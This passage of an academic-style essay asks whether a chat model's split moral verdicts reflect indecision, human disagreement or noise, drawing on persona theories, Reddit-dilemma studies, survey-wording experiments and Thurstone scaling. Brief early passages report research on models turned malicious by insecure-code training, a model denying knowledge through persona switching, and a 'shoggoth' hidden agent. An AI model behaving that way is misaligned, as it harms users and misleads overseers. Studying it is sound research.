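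A model could have moral views even if it has no secret number. The number has to be new in each game, so the system needs somewhere to store it. A view on animal testing could be part of the model's weights, the parameters that training sets, and so be the same in every conversation. Whether chat models have such views depends on what post-training does to the mixture of simulated speakers.

### One Assistant

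Marks and colleagues propose that post-training refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, and that the Assistant's traits, beliefs and goals largely determine how the chat model behaves. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that reply. For instance, training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is more likely to be malicious, so the example is evidence that the Assistant is malicious. The model doesn't start expressing such wishes if the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, because doing what a customer asks isn't a sign of malice.

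In its strictest form, this is the view of fine-tuning as conditioning. The base model has a distribution over hypotheses about who wrote a text, and each training example shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it, as in Bayesian updating. Suppose the weights for critics and defenders of animal testing start at 60/40, and that each of 20 training replies is 1.2 times as likely to come from a critic, perhaps because critics write more gently. The odds rise to

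1.5 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 57.5

so the share of critics is now 98 percent, even if no reply mentioned animals. The post-training formula that Dierking and colleagues give has the same shape, with exp(β × reward) multiplying the old odds where the evidence does so here.

If post-training settles on one Assistant, the sum in the mixture formula is left with a single large term:

p(verdict | question) ≈ p(verdict | Assistant, question)

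The spread of a chat model's verdicts should then come mostly from within that character, while the spread of its base model's verdicts may still cover many characters.

But a training example can only help distinguish between characters who would have answered it differently. A critic of animal testing is as likely as a defender to give a helpful reply about spreadsheets, so such a reply leaves the odds between them at 1.5. Post-training might establish that the Assistant is polite and knowledgeable and still leave two versions of it, one of which condemns animal testing. Marks and colleagues describe something similar in arithmetic. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered "No" and then apologised. Their best guess is that the model was trying to combine contradictory beliefs about the Assistant, namely that it says "no" to such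 questions and that it knows the answer.

A model may leave open what the Assistant thinks about animal testing, and it would be odd to call such an Assistant undecided. A novel can leave open whether its detective believes in God without making the detective an agnostic. A model that leaves the Assistant's view open and a model that portrays an Assistant who is torn would both produce a 60/40 split on a forced choice, and we can't tell which we have just from knowing that the model was post-trained on one character.

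### Is there anything besides the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant explains. They set out a range of views:

- On the operating-system view, the model is a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to the characters it runs.
- On the router view, post-training may also create a simple mechanism that selects personas and in doing so serves an aim that none of them has.
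- On the shoggoth view, which borrows the name of a monster from horror fiction, the model is itself an alien agent and the Assistant is its mask.

The operating-system view fits the mixture formula best, because only the characters would have views on animal testing. A router that switches between characters would complicate this. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers have trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might do this by switching from Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, and then neither character would be lying. A router could likewise give questions about animals to one character and questions about war to another, so that the verdicts clashed although each character was consistent. Routing does less to explain a split under one fixed prompt, since the router would start from the same state every time. If the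 shoggoth view is correct, we might not know why the model gave a verdict even if we understood the Assistant completely.

A coin-flip experiment counts against the idea that a chat model is still purely a predictor. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised one of two tasks, depending on the flip. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the message from just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails, it gave substantially higher probability to the result that led to the task it preferred. Its base model typically gave each side about 50 percent.

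A good predictor has no reason to expect a coin to land the way the Assistant prefers, and the user was writing. The result suggests that fine-tuning does more than update the model's beliefs about the author. Defenders of the operating-system view can reply that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, including the words of other characters. If so, the other speakers in a chat model's mixture are not independent of the Assistant, and experiments that assign personas to a chat model will partly measure the Assistant too.

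Evidence from inside the models mostly favours Marks and colleagues. They cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in the internal activity of chat models that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. But Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect. Representations left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers will keep finding reused personas and miss whatever post-training has added.

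### The Assistant among the other personas

A prompt can still bring out the other characters after post-training. The Assistant may be just the most probable of them, or it may have a special status. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, studied this question through how personas recognise their own writing. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, summarised 30 news articles in the voices of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare. G. then put the model into each persona, as well as its default Assistant, and asked whether it had written a given summary.

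The Assistant claimed 89 percent of the librarian's summaries and 5 percent of the pirate's. The best explanation was that it claimed texts by personas whose internal representation was close to its own. For more distinctive personas, such as the pirate, the best predictor of whether they would claim a text was how much less surprising it was to them than to the Assistant, even if neither had written it. G. also tried every other persona as the standard of comparison. The Assistant was among the three best standards out of 23 for seven of the eight most distinctive personas, and no other persona did as well.

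G. suggests that the model is weighing two hypotheses, "I wrote this" and "the Assistant wrote this", with the Assistant as the standard alternative. On this evidence, a chat model's speakers aren't equals, which supports giving the Assistant most of the weight in the formula. The support is limited because the evidence is correlational and comes from one 2024 model on the task of recognising summaries. The librarian, the professor and the academic were also close to the Assistant and hard to tell apart from it. Characters this similar could sound alike and still differ about animal testing.

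### Whose view would it be?

Whether a 60/40 split counts as disagreement also depends on how we count the holders of views. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses which thing connected with a language model, if any, we should identify as a mind. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model itself, partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs would fit it. A particular piece of hardware is also unsuitable, because one conversation can move between data centres and one chip can serve many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin find the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation, more promising. They also propose two candidates that involve personas, one at the level of the conversation and the other at the level of the model.

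Jonathan Birch, also a philosopher, objects that nothing in a conversation lasts long enough to hold a view. He thinks only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of the computation with the next, so the character we seem to be talking to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that later steps also draw on stored results from earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 streams of such information. Kocakir and Ugurdag stress that the model could recompute everything in this store from the transcript. The two points are compatible, because the store can hold a rich interpretation of what the speakers have said so far, but not a secret choice that differs between conversations with identical text.

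If the holder is the model, or a persona that belongs to the model, then one holder gave all 100 answers about animal testing and contradicted itself many times, which could count as indecision. If the holder is a virtual instance, there were 100 holders, and 60 of them disagreed with the other 40. But all 100 were in the same state until they answered, so if any of them was confident beforehand, they were all confident of the same verdict. The disagreement between them is real, but it begins only with the answers.

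## The view that the spread mirrors how contested a question is

On this view, a model splits its verdicts on animal testing 60/40 because it has learned roughly how people divide on the question, and it can produce that split without simulating anyone.

The main argument for this reading is the one from pre-training in the first section, which a general formula makes precise. Let p be the actual distribution of verdicts in texts that give no clue about the writer, and q the distribution that the model predicts. Then

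average penalty = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term is the entropy of the human verdicts, which the model can't change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so an ideal predictor matches p.

### A share without speakers

On a single question, the mixture reading predicts the same spread of verdicts as the view that the model has stored the share of people who hold each opinion. The predictions differ only when one conversation contains several questions. Suppose 60 percent of people condemn animal testing, 50 percent condemn fur, and everyone who condemns fur also condemns testing. If the model in effect draws one speaker per conversation, it will condemn both practices in half of its conversations and will never condemn fur while accepting testing. If it stores the two shares as separate facts and samples each verdict independently, it will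 condemn both in only 30 percent of its conversations (0.6 × 0.5). In another 20 percent, it will condemn fur and accept testing (0.4 × 0.5), a combination that nobody in the population holds.

For a series of questions, the argument from training favours the mixture, because the first verdict gives a clue about the writer that an ideal predictor would use for later ones. A real model might instead take the shortcut of learning separate shares for each question. Many forum comments give one verdict on one matter, so they reveal little about how a writer's views fit together. News articles also report poll results, so a model can learn some of the shares as facts, just as it learns the populations of cities.

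### Whose division it would be

The distribution p describes texts, so the first candidate for the population behind the spread is the people who write them. This group changes with the prompt, which affects which texts are relevant. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares moral ratings of the same short scenarios in nine languages. When the scenarios were ambiguous, ratings in Danish and Japanese were markedly less accepting of predatory behaviour by the state than ratings in Hindi and Bengali, whose speakers mostly live in countries with more perceived corruption. The effect varied by scenario, with a standard deviation across languages of 0.040 for one ambiguous scenario and 0.341 for another. Different communities of writers would explain these results. But a question in Danish is also evidence that a Danish speaker will answer it, so the results fit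 the mixture reading equally well.

A text collection over-represents people who write a lot, while surveys try to represent a whole population. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compares models' moral ratings with data from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. The models rated most topics as more acceptable than the survey respondents did, and their ratings varied less across cultures than the respondents' did.

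When developers train a model on labelled examples, the relevant population is the annotators who labelled them, and there may be only a handful. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, combined three collections of texts that annotators had labelled for moral themes such as care and fairness. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the score for care was 0.71 among 23 trained annotators of tweets and 0.33 among 654 crowd workers who labelled news articles. The texts differed too, so the difference in annotators may not explain the whole gap, but a model trained on the news labels would learn that care is a much more contested label.

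The raters in post-training are a third group, and they usually compare answers instead of giving their own verdicts. A rater who accepts animal testing may still prefer a thoughtful answer that condemns it. The model learns from such ratings which answers people like. The raters also were not chosen to estimate public opinion.

### Comparing models with a forum

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* is the most direct test of whether models' verdicts are split the way people's are. Its dilemmas come from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 replies, and kept the replies that clearly sided with or against the poster. Because models may have seen the forum during training, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's typical language. They then asked it three times whether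 each retelling seemed to come from the forum, and kept the 7.2 percent for which it answered no every time. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 each.

The retelling also removed the models' tendency to side with whoever was telling the story. With the original posts, the models matched the commenters well when over 90 percent supported the poster, but much less well when over 90 percent condemned the poster. After the retelling, they did about equally well in both cases.

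Ten models from six families judged each dilemma as many times as humans had, at a temperature of 1. The measure of alignment was the absolute difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts. OpenAI's models came closest, with an average difference of 23 to 25 percentage points, compared with 29 to 34 for the others. Asking a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender gave a difference of 29 points. A "council" that pooled verdicts from different models came closer than any single model, with a difference of 22 points.

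Alignment was good where at least 90 percent of people agreed and fell steadily as they became more divided. On the most divided dilemmas, the council differed from the human split by about 30 points and the OpenAI models by 34. If people split evenly, a 34-point gap means a model gives one of the two verdicts about 84 percent of the time. The *Pluralistic Moral Gap* preprint reports that the more frequent verdict was usually "acceptable".

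Pavlovic and Poesio had found a similar pattern in judgments of abusive and offensive messages. At a temperature of 0.8, GPT-3.5 Turbo's shares differed from the annotators' by 7 points in a collection where annotators were unanimous about 86 percent of the messages, by 13 points in one where they were unanimous about 69 percent, and by 25 points in one where they were unanimous about 42 percent.

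These results rule out a close match between the spread and the human division, at least for these models and populations, but they leave open a looser connection. A model that always split 90/10 in favour of the majority verdict would miss by 5 points when people split 95/5 and by 35 points when they split 55/45, so its alignment would fall with disagreement although its spread never changed. A model whose spread widened a little on contested questions would show much the same decline. Detecting that widening requires checking whether the model's entropy rises with human entropy, which an average difference in shares doesn't measure.

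The comparison with temperature 0 is also weak evidence. Every model came 3 to 12 points closer to the human shares at temperature 1. But any extra randomness moves a one-sided model towards 50/50, which improves its score on divided dilemmas even if the randomness is unrelated to human opinion.

### Values and Dynamic Moral Profiling

The researchers also compared the reasons that people and models gave. A classifier found 3,783 different expressions of value in the written explanations, many of them nearly identical, such as the emotional well-being of two different relatives. These were clustered automatically, and then five human annotators merged and corrected the groups, leaving 60 values, including autonomy, loyalty, privacy and punctuality.

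Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models' top ten made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for the human top ten. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of the human ones. The models therefore gave less varied reasons as well as less varied verdicts, and the difference in reasons was largest on the ambiguous dilemmas. These are separate findings, because a model that tracked only the share of each verdict could have reproduced the human split while still drawing on this narrow set of reasons.

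Dynamic Moral Profiling is a way of prompting that tries to close both. It starts from G₀, the frequency of each of the 60 values in the human explanations. For each topic t, it draws a distribution over values:

Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(α × G₀)

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. The number α, which the researchers set to 10, controls how closely a topic follows the overall frequencies. For each human judgment of a dilemma, they drew a profile of a few weighted values from Gₜ and told the model to judge entirely by that profile. A profile might stress family and loyalty, for example, or autonomy and comfort. The profiles contain no information about how people judged that dilemma.

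The average difference from the human shares fell from the council's 22 points to 8, which the researchers report as a 64.3 percent improvement. On the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5. The top ten values now made up 51.3 percent of mentions. Profiles based on the six broad themes of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of morality, did not improve on the earlier methods. On 300 new dilemmas not used to build the list of values, profiling reduced the difference from 24 points to 11. The researchers also merged several profiles into a single balanced answer for users who ask only once. People rated these answers as more pluralistic but preferred them to ordinary ones only 51.6 percent of the time.

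The 5-point figure needs some caution. With 32 judgments of an evenly split dilemma, a model with exactly the right probabilities would still be about 7 points off on average, by chance alone. Reducing that average to 5 points would take about 64 judgments per dilemma, twice the usual number. The result also depends heavily on α. The average difference was 18.2 points with α at 1 and 14.2 with α at 50.

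In profiling, each prompt describes a different judge, and the variety among the judges comes from the human explanations. Profiling's success suggests that models can turn a realistic mix of values into a roughly realistic mix of verdicts. It doesn't support the view that a model's ordinary spread mirrors how contested a question is, because that spread was off by 22 points or more before the researchers supplied the mix.

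### Human label variation

Researchers who train models on labelled text use the term "human label variation" for differences between people's labels for the same item. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, measured whether models' entropy rises with this variation. Their three datasets contained tweets and Reddit posts labelled for moral foundations, and arguments labelled for human values such as being polite. They trained two older and much smaller models, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, on different versions of the labels. The table gives the correlation between human and model entropy, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking.

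| Model and training labels | Arguments | Reddit posts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, majority label only | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa, share of annotators choosing each label | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Flan-T5, majority label only | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Flan-T5, each annotator's label as a separate example | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Flan-T5, number of annotators choosing each label | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

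RoBERTa was less certain about items that divided the annotators even when its training labels didn't show the division, so it can't have learned from those labels how the annotators split. More likely, some texts are hard for both people and models to classify. Long and complex texts tended to divide the annotators, and complexity was also the feature that most affected the models' uncertainty.

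The fourth row of the table bears on the argument from training. Giving a model each annotator's label separately resembles pre-training, which presents one writer's verdict at a time. In theory, the model still gets the lowest penalty by matching the share of annotators who chose each label, yet Flan-T5's entropy was almost unrelated to human disagreement on the Reddit and Twitter collections. Its accuracy on them also dropped sharply, so the training may have failed. Either way, an argument about the ideal predictor doesn't show that a particular model comes close to it.

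Both kinds of label concern the moral content of a text, and a person can recognise an appeal to loyalty without judging whether the speaker is right. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which covers a similar task, found that the same items aren't always easy for models and people. Models agreed with one another more often about moralizing texts (43 percent) than about other texts (24 percent), while human annotators agreed less often about moralizing texts (22 percent) than about other texts (57 percent).

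### After post-training

Even if a base model's spread matched the division among writers, post-training could destroy the match. Pavlovic and Poesio note that two earlier studies found opinion distributions with almost no entropy in text-davinci-003, a post-trained OpenAI model. Models' verdicts on posts from the Reddit forum are also much less spread out than human verdicts. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, DeepSeek V3 had an average entropy of 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was among the less certain models. The human judgments in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* ranged evenly from near-unanimous to near-even, which implies an average of about 0.7 bits. The two studies used different posts and sets of verdicts, but that hardly accounts for so large a difference.

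Raising the temperature to counter the narrowing helped only a little in Pavlovic and Poesio's tests. On the most disputed messages, the average miss fell from 26 points near temperature 0 to 22 points at temperature 2. In the formula from the first section, post-training adds β × reward gap to the log-odds of a verdict. A higher temperature can't undo that in general, because it divides the log-odds by T.

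Suppose the base model answers "wrong" 60 percent of the time on one question and 40 percent on another, and the reward favours "wrong" equally on both, with β × reward gap equal to 3. The splits become 97/3 and 93/7. A temperature of about 8.4 restores the first to 60/40 but turns the second into 58/42, so the majority verdict on the second question is now "wrong" when it was originally "not wrong". The entropy on each question is close to the base model's, but the two questions now have almost the same split.

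### What a human split is made of

So far, the human division has served as a fixed target. But a human split can itself combine disagreement with indecision, as the kidney study showed. For a verdict with two options, we can measure the two parts if the same people answer more than once. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i says "wrong" on a given occasion, and p the average over everyone. Then

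p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ between people + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part measures disagreement between people, and the second measures variation within each person. If 60 percent of people are certain that an act is wrong and 40 percent are certain that it isn't, the first part is 0.24 and the second is 0. If each person instead wavers, calling the act wrong 60 percent of the time, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.24.

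The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues allows a rough estimate. In its larger experiment, 52 participants saw three controversial pairs of patients up to 20 times each. For the 63/37 pair described earlier, the average rate of usual answers was 85.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points. The part within people is therefore

0.858 − 0.858² − 0.141² ≈ 0.102

out of a total of 0.632 × 0.368 ≈ 0.233, or about 44 percent. The same calculation gives 39 percent for a pair that split 53 to 47, and 42 percent for one that split 72 to 28. Variation within people therefore made up around two-fifths of each split.

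Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) found a similar proportion with a different method in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*. They asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, and asked again six to eight days later. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Ratings from the two occasions correlated at 0.66. If the variation within people is random and equally large each time, about two-thirds of the variance came from lasting differences between people and one-third from changes within them.

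Most of these changes were a matter of degree. On a typical dilemma, 49 percent of participants changed their rating, but only 14 percent moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. Those who switched sides moved by 3.56 points on average, more than half the length of the scale. Forty-six percent of participants never switched sides on any dilemma. The instability doesn't seem peculiar to life-and-death cases, since *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that judgments about such dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general moral questionnaires.

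A person's answers may vary for reasons other than indecision, such as learning something, reconsidering, being tired or pressing the wrong button. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested for changes of mind by asking their participants a third time. People who had switched sides between the first two occasions were more likely to switch again, and those who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion accounted for only about a fifth of the switches. Careless mistakes don't explain much of the kidney results either. When Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice, participants changed it less than 2 percent of the time.

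The kidney study offers better evidence that people wavered because the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as years of life gained and time spent waiting. Participants were less consistent when these weights made the two patients nearly equal. They also took longer to give answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 for one pair). Much of the variation within each person's answers therefore looks like real indecision.

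If a model reproduced a human split of this kind exactly, its spread would reflect human indecision as well as human disagreement. The model can learn little from its training text about how to tell them apart, because a typical commenter gives only one verdict on a case. Falk and Lapesa recommend that researchers also record how confident each annotator is, which would supply some of the missing information. The training text may also understate indecision, since people who feel torn have less reason to post a verdict.

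People also tend to be individually undecided on the same questions they disagree about. In the larger kidney experiment, participants gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent of the time for the controversial pairs. If a model's entropy rose with human disagreement, the model might have learned how people divide, or it might be undecided about the same cases as individual people are.

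## The view that the spread is mostly noise

Noise means variation in a model's verdicts that carries no information about the moral question, whether it comes from random sampling or from a bias towards a particular word. If noise explained nearly all of the spread, chance would determine which questions had the widest spread. Suppose a model had the same underlying 80/20 split on every question and a researcher asked each question 15 times. By chance, some questions would get 15 identical answers and others a 9/6 split. If the researcher then asked each question another 15 times, the ones that varied most in the first round would be no more likely than the rest to vary in the second. They also wouldn't tend to be the questions where other models varied, people disagreed, or a small change to the story changed the verdict.

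### Answers that change with the form of the question

The best evidence for noise comes from researchers who gave models opinion surveys and changed details that shouldn't matter. In an early study, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online political quiz. They set the temperature to 0 and tried ten versions of the opening question, which differed only in phrases such as "your opinion" or "your view". Mistral 7B agreed with 14 of the propositions under some versions and disagreed with them under others, and GPT-3.5 did the same with 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view".

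Röttger and colleagues also let the two models answer in free text, as long as they took a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions, each model went from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free text, and neither model switched the other way on any proposition. Random errors would have produced changes in both directions, so the format must have shifted the answers in one direction.

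Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys, reversed the order of the options, and asked the models to answer with either an option's number or its text. These changes often moved a model's answers, on average, by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). A researcher who used only one layout could therefore mistake its effect for a cultural leaning.

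Some of their other changes are harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Khan and colleagues had models rate pairs of job application letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect when the letters differed in whether they stressed long-term or short-term goals (0.770 on a scale from −1 to 1) and almost none when they differed in their attitude to hierarchy (0.015). But an undecided agent might well change its mind after thinking, and would have good reason to.

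Both sets of survey experiments varied the prompt at a temperature of 0, whereas a verdict spread comes from a single prompt. They show that a 60/40 split under one layout might have been 40/60 under another, but they don't establish whether the variation under one layout is noise. Röttger and colleagues found that the contradictions were concentrated in a subset of the propositions, which suggests that models were less settled on those. The counts alone are weak evidence of this, because about 14 of the 62 propositions would have shown a contradiction even if every answer had the same 2.5 percent chance of being a slip. A better test is to measure the spread on each question and see whether it predicts anything else.

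### The Fragility study

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran this test on the 2,939 Reddit dilemmas described earlier, which people had posted between January and March 2025. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced nearly 30,000 altered versions using eleven kinds of edit:

- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as the weather.
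- Two point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang.
- Six persuasion edits added a remark that might shift the blame, for example that all the narrator's friends were on the narrator's side.

Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and agreed that all 100 kept the central conflict. Four models then gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered versions. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed and, for comparison, the percentage of dilemmas on which a model gave different verdicts over three identical runs. The last column comes from a smaller test on 100 unedited posts, in which the researchers moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers usually put them.

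| Model | Identical runs | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 21 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits mostly changed the models' verdicts no more often than the models ordinarily disagreed with themselves. That holds on average but not for GPT-4.1, which changed its verdict after trivial edits almost twice as often as it disagreed with itself. GPT-4.1 also had the narrowest spread of the four models, yet moving the instructions changed 39 percent of its verdicts. A narrow spread under one prompt therefore does not rule out noise from the prompt's format.

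The link between entropy and changed verdicts mentioned earlier comes from 200 posts that each model judged 15 times at a temperature of 0.4. The researchers divided the entropy by its maximum for five options, so a score of 1 means all five verdicts are equally common. A 60/40 split between two verdicts gives a score of about 0.42. They counted a verdict on an edited post as a flip if it differed from the verdict in run 1. They calculated the entropy only from runs 2 to 15, so that a chance result in run 1 couldn't affect both measures.

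This analysis produced the correlations of 0.23 to 0.49, although the study's abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. A statistical model fitted to the same data predicted a 15 to 25 percent chance of a flip at an entropy of 0.05 and a 35 to 55 percent chance at 0.4.

Pure noise can't explain these correlations. If every post had the same underlying spread, the entropy of the verdicts in 14 of the runs wouldn't predict whether later verdicts would differ from the verdict in the remaining run. Some posts must therefore reliably produce more varied verdicts than others.

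The correlations are weaker evidence that high-entropy posts are easier to influence. When a model is split 60/40, two verdicts drawn at random differ 48 percent of the time even if nobody edits the post. That rate is already within the range predicted for high-entropy posts, so many of their flips may have been new draws from the same split. The edits must have had an effect on the low-entropy posts, where new draws would rarely differ.

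The direction of the changes is further evidence against pure noise. In one post, the narrator tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. When an edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him. Across all posts, this kind of self-justification made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator, while surface edits had no consistent direction. Verdicts that blamed no one also changed more often, in 54.0 percent of cases, compared with 8.9 percent for verdicts that blamed only the other party.

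Some of these flips may be reasonable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story from another point of view can subtly change how responsible someone seems. The persuasion edits also sometimes add real evidence, such as a history of bad behaviour.

Reliable differences between posts in how much verdicts vary fit both the indecision and contestedness readings. An undecided agent would waver most when the reasons on each side were nearly balanced, and a model that had learned how people divide would vary most on divisive posts. Either pattern would recur in every set of runs, and a small edit could change the most common verdict on a post where verdicts were almost evenly split.

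### When noise meets a close decision

The evidence against pure noise doesn't mean that noise is absent. A model from early psychology explains how it can combine with indecision. Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to account for the fact that people who compare the same two weights or handwriting samples don't always give the same answer. He proposed that each item makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that people choose the item whose impression is stronger at that moment. If the impressions follow bell curves and vary independently,

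P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is the average strength of an impression, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The top of the fraction is the margin between the options, and the bottom is the noise.

For animal testing, let A be the case for "wrong" and B the case for "not wrong". For 60 percent of verdicts to be "wrong", A's margin over B must be about 0.25 standard deviations of the noise, since Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.6. The noise makes the verdicts vary, and the size of the margin determines how much. Without noise, even a tiny margin for A would give "wrong" every time, like the rational agent who always gives the likelier answer.

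A margin of 1 with noise of 4 produces the same 60/40 split as a margin of 10 with noise of 40. The first model is fairly steady, but the two sides are nearly balanced. The second has a much stronger case for "wrong" but is erratic. If we add a fact that strengthens the case for "wrong" by 5 units in both, the share of "wrong" verdicts rises to Φ(6/4), or 93 percent, in the steady model, but only to Φ(15/40), or 65 percent, in the erratic one. This comparison works only if the fact carries the same weight for both models, which is difficult to establish.

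A single question can't separate the margin from the noise, because it gives one share for two unknowns. Thurstone showed that comparing several items with each other helps. Comparing every pair among n items gives n(n − 1)/2 shares. Each item has an average and a standard deviation, but these can only be measured relative to one chosen item, which sets the zero and the unit of the scale. That leaves 2n − 2 unknowns, so at least four items are needed, which give six shares for six unknowns.

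Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, applied the method to a moral question. He asked 266 students at the University of Chicago which of two offences was more serious, for all 171 pairs of 19 offences. From their answers, he gave seduction an average of 2.273 and a standard deviation of 0.438, and forgery 1.562 and 0.613. The formula then predicts

Φ((2.273 − 1.562) / √(0.438² + 0.613²)) = Φ(0.94) ≈ 0.83

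so 83 percent of students should have considered seduction worse, and 82 percent did. Other predictions were sometimes off by 6 or 7 points.

### Fitting one scale of value to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used Thurstone's formula to study what language models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You save a child from terminal illness", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, using an algorithm to select the most informative pairs. For most experiments, they gave a model each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and they combined the answers from both orders of the options. They then fitted an average and a variance for each outcome to best explain the choices. The average is the outcome's utility, a number for how much the model values it.

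The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

This is good evidence that the choices aren't pure noise, but it is weaker evidence about the spread. To score the fit, the researchers checked only whether the formula predicted the more common choice. A prediction of 51 percent counts as correct even if the model chose that option every time. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports ten answers to each of 10,296 pairs of scenarios and uses the same kind of accuracy score to measure coherence. A high score shows that the options have a stable order, but the variation around that order could still have almost any cause.

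The utilities also changed little when Mazeika and colleagues altered the language, punctuation, question wording or option labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. This is compatible with the instability that Khan and colleagues found, because each utility draws on many comparisons, which averages out some of the noise, and many of the 500 outcomes are far apart in value. The overall ranking can therefore stay much the same while choices between outcomes of similar value keep changing.

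The order of the options also mattered most in close choices. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. In either order, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always pick A" as a strategy models have learned for expressing indifference. They counted such cases as 50/50, which made the formula fit better.

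The car example suggests that sensitivity to order can be a sign of a close choice. This complicates how to read the MoralChoice survey, where entropy from switching sides between question forms seemed to reflect only sensitivity to wording. But the pattern can be explained without a strategy, because a constant bias towards the first option would also decide only the close choices. Averaging the two orders would cancel that bias and improve the fit just as well.

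Indifference can also be a settled view. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues then had it compare lives from the same 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "no preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, unequal preferences reappeared. Someone convinced that all lives are equally valuable would have to favour one country in a forced choice, so the resulting spread wouldn't show doubt about the moral question. The neutral answers might instead be learned answers about equality, with a small leaning that appears only in forced choices. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates between lives, so their result doesn't directly test the size of the original differences.

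### What the formula assumes about the chooser

Treating variation as noise around one utility assumes that a single chooser, with constant average values, gives every answer. Thurstone's formula began as an account of one person judging repeatedly, but his data on offences came from 266 people who each judged every pair once. He called this "a weak point in the argument". The good fit therefore can't show that a single wavering judge produced the answers, since the answers in his experiment came from many people.

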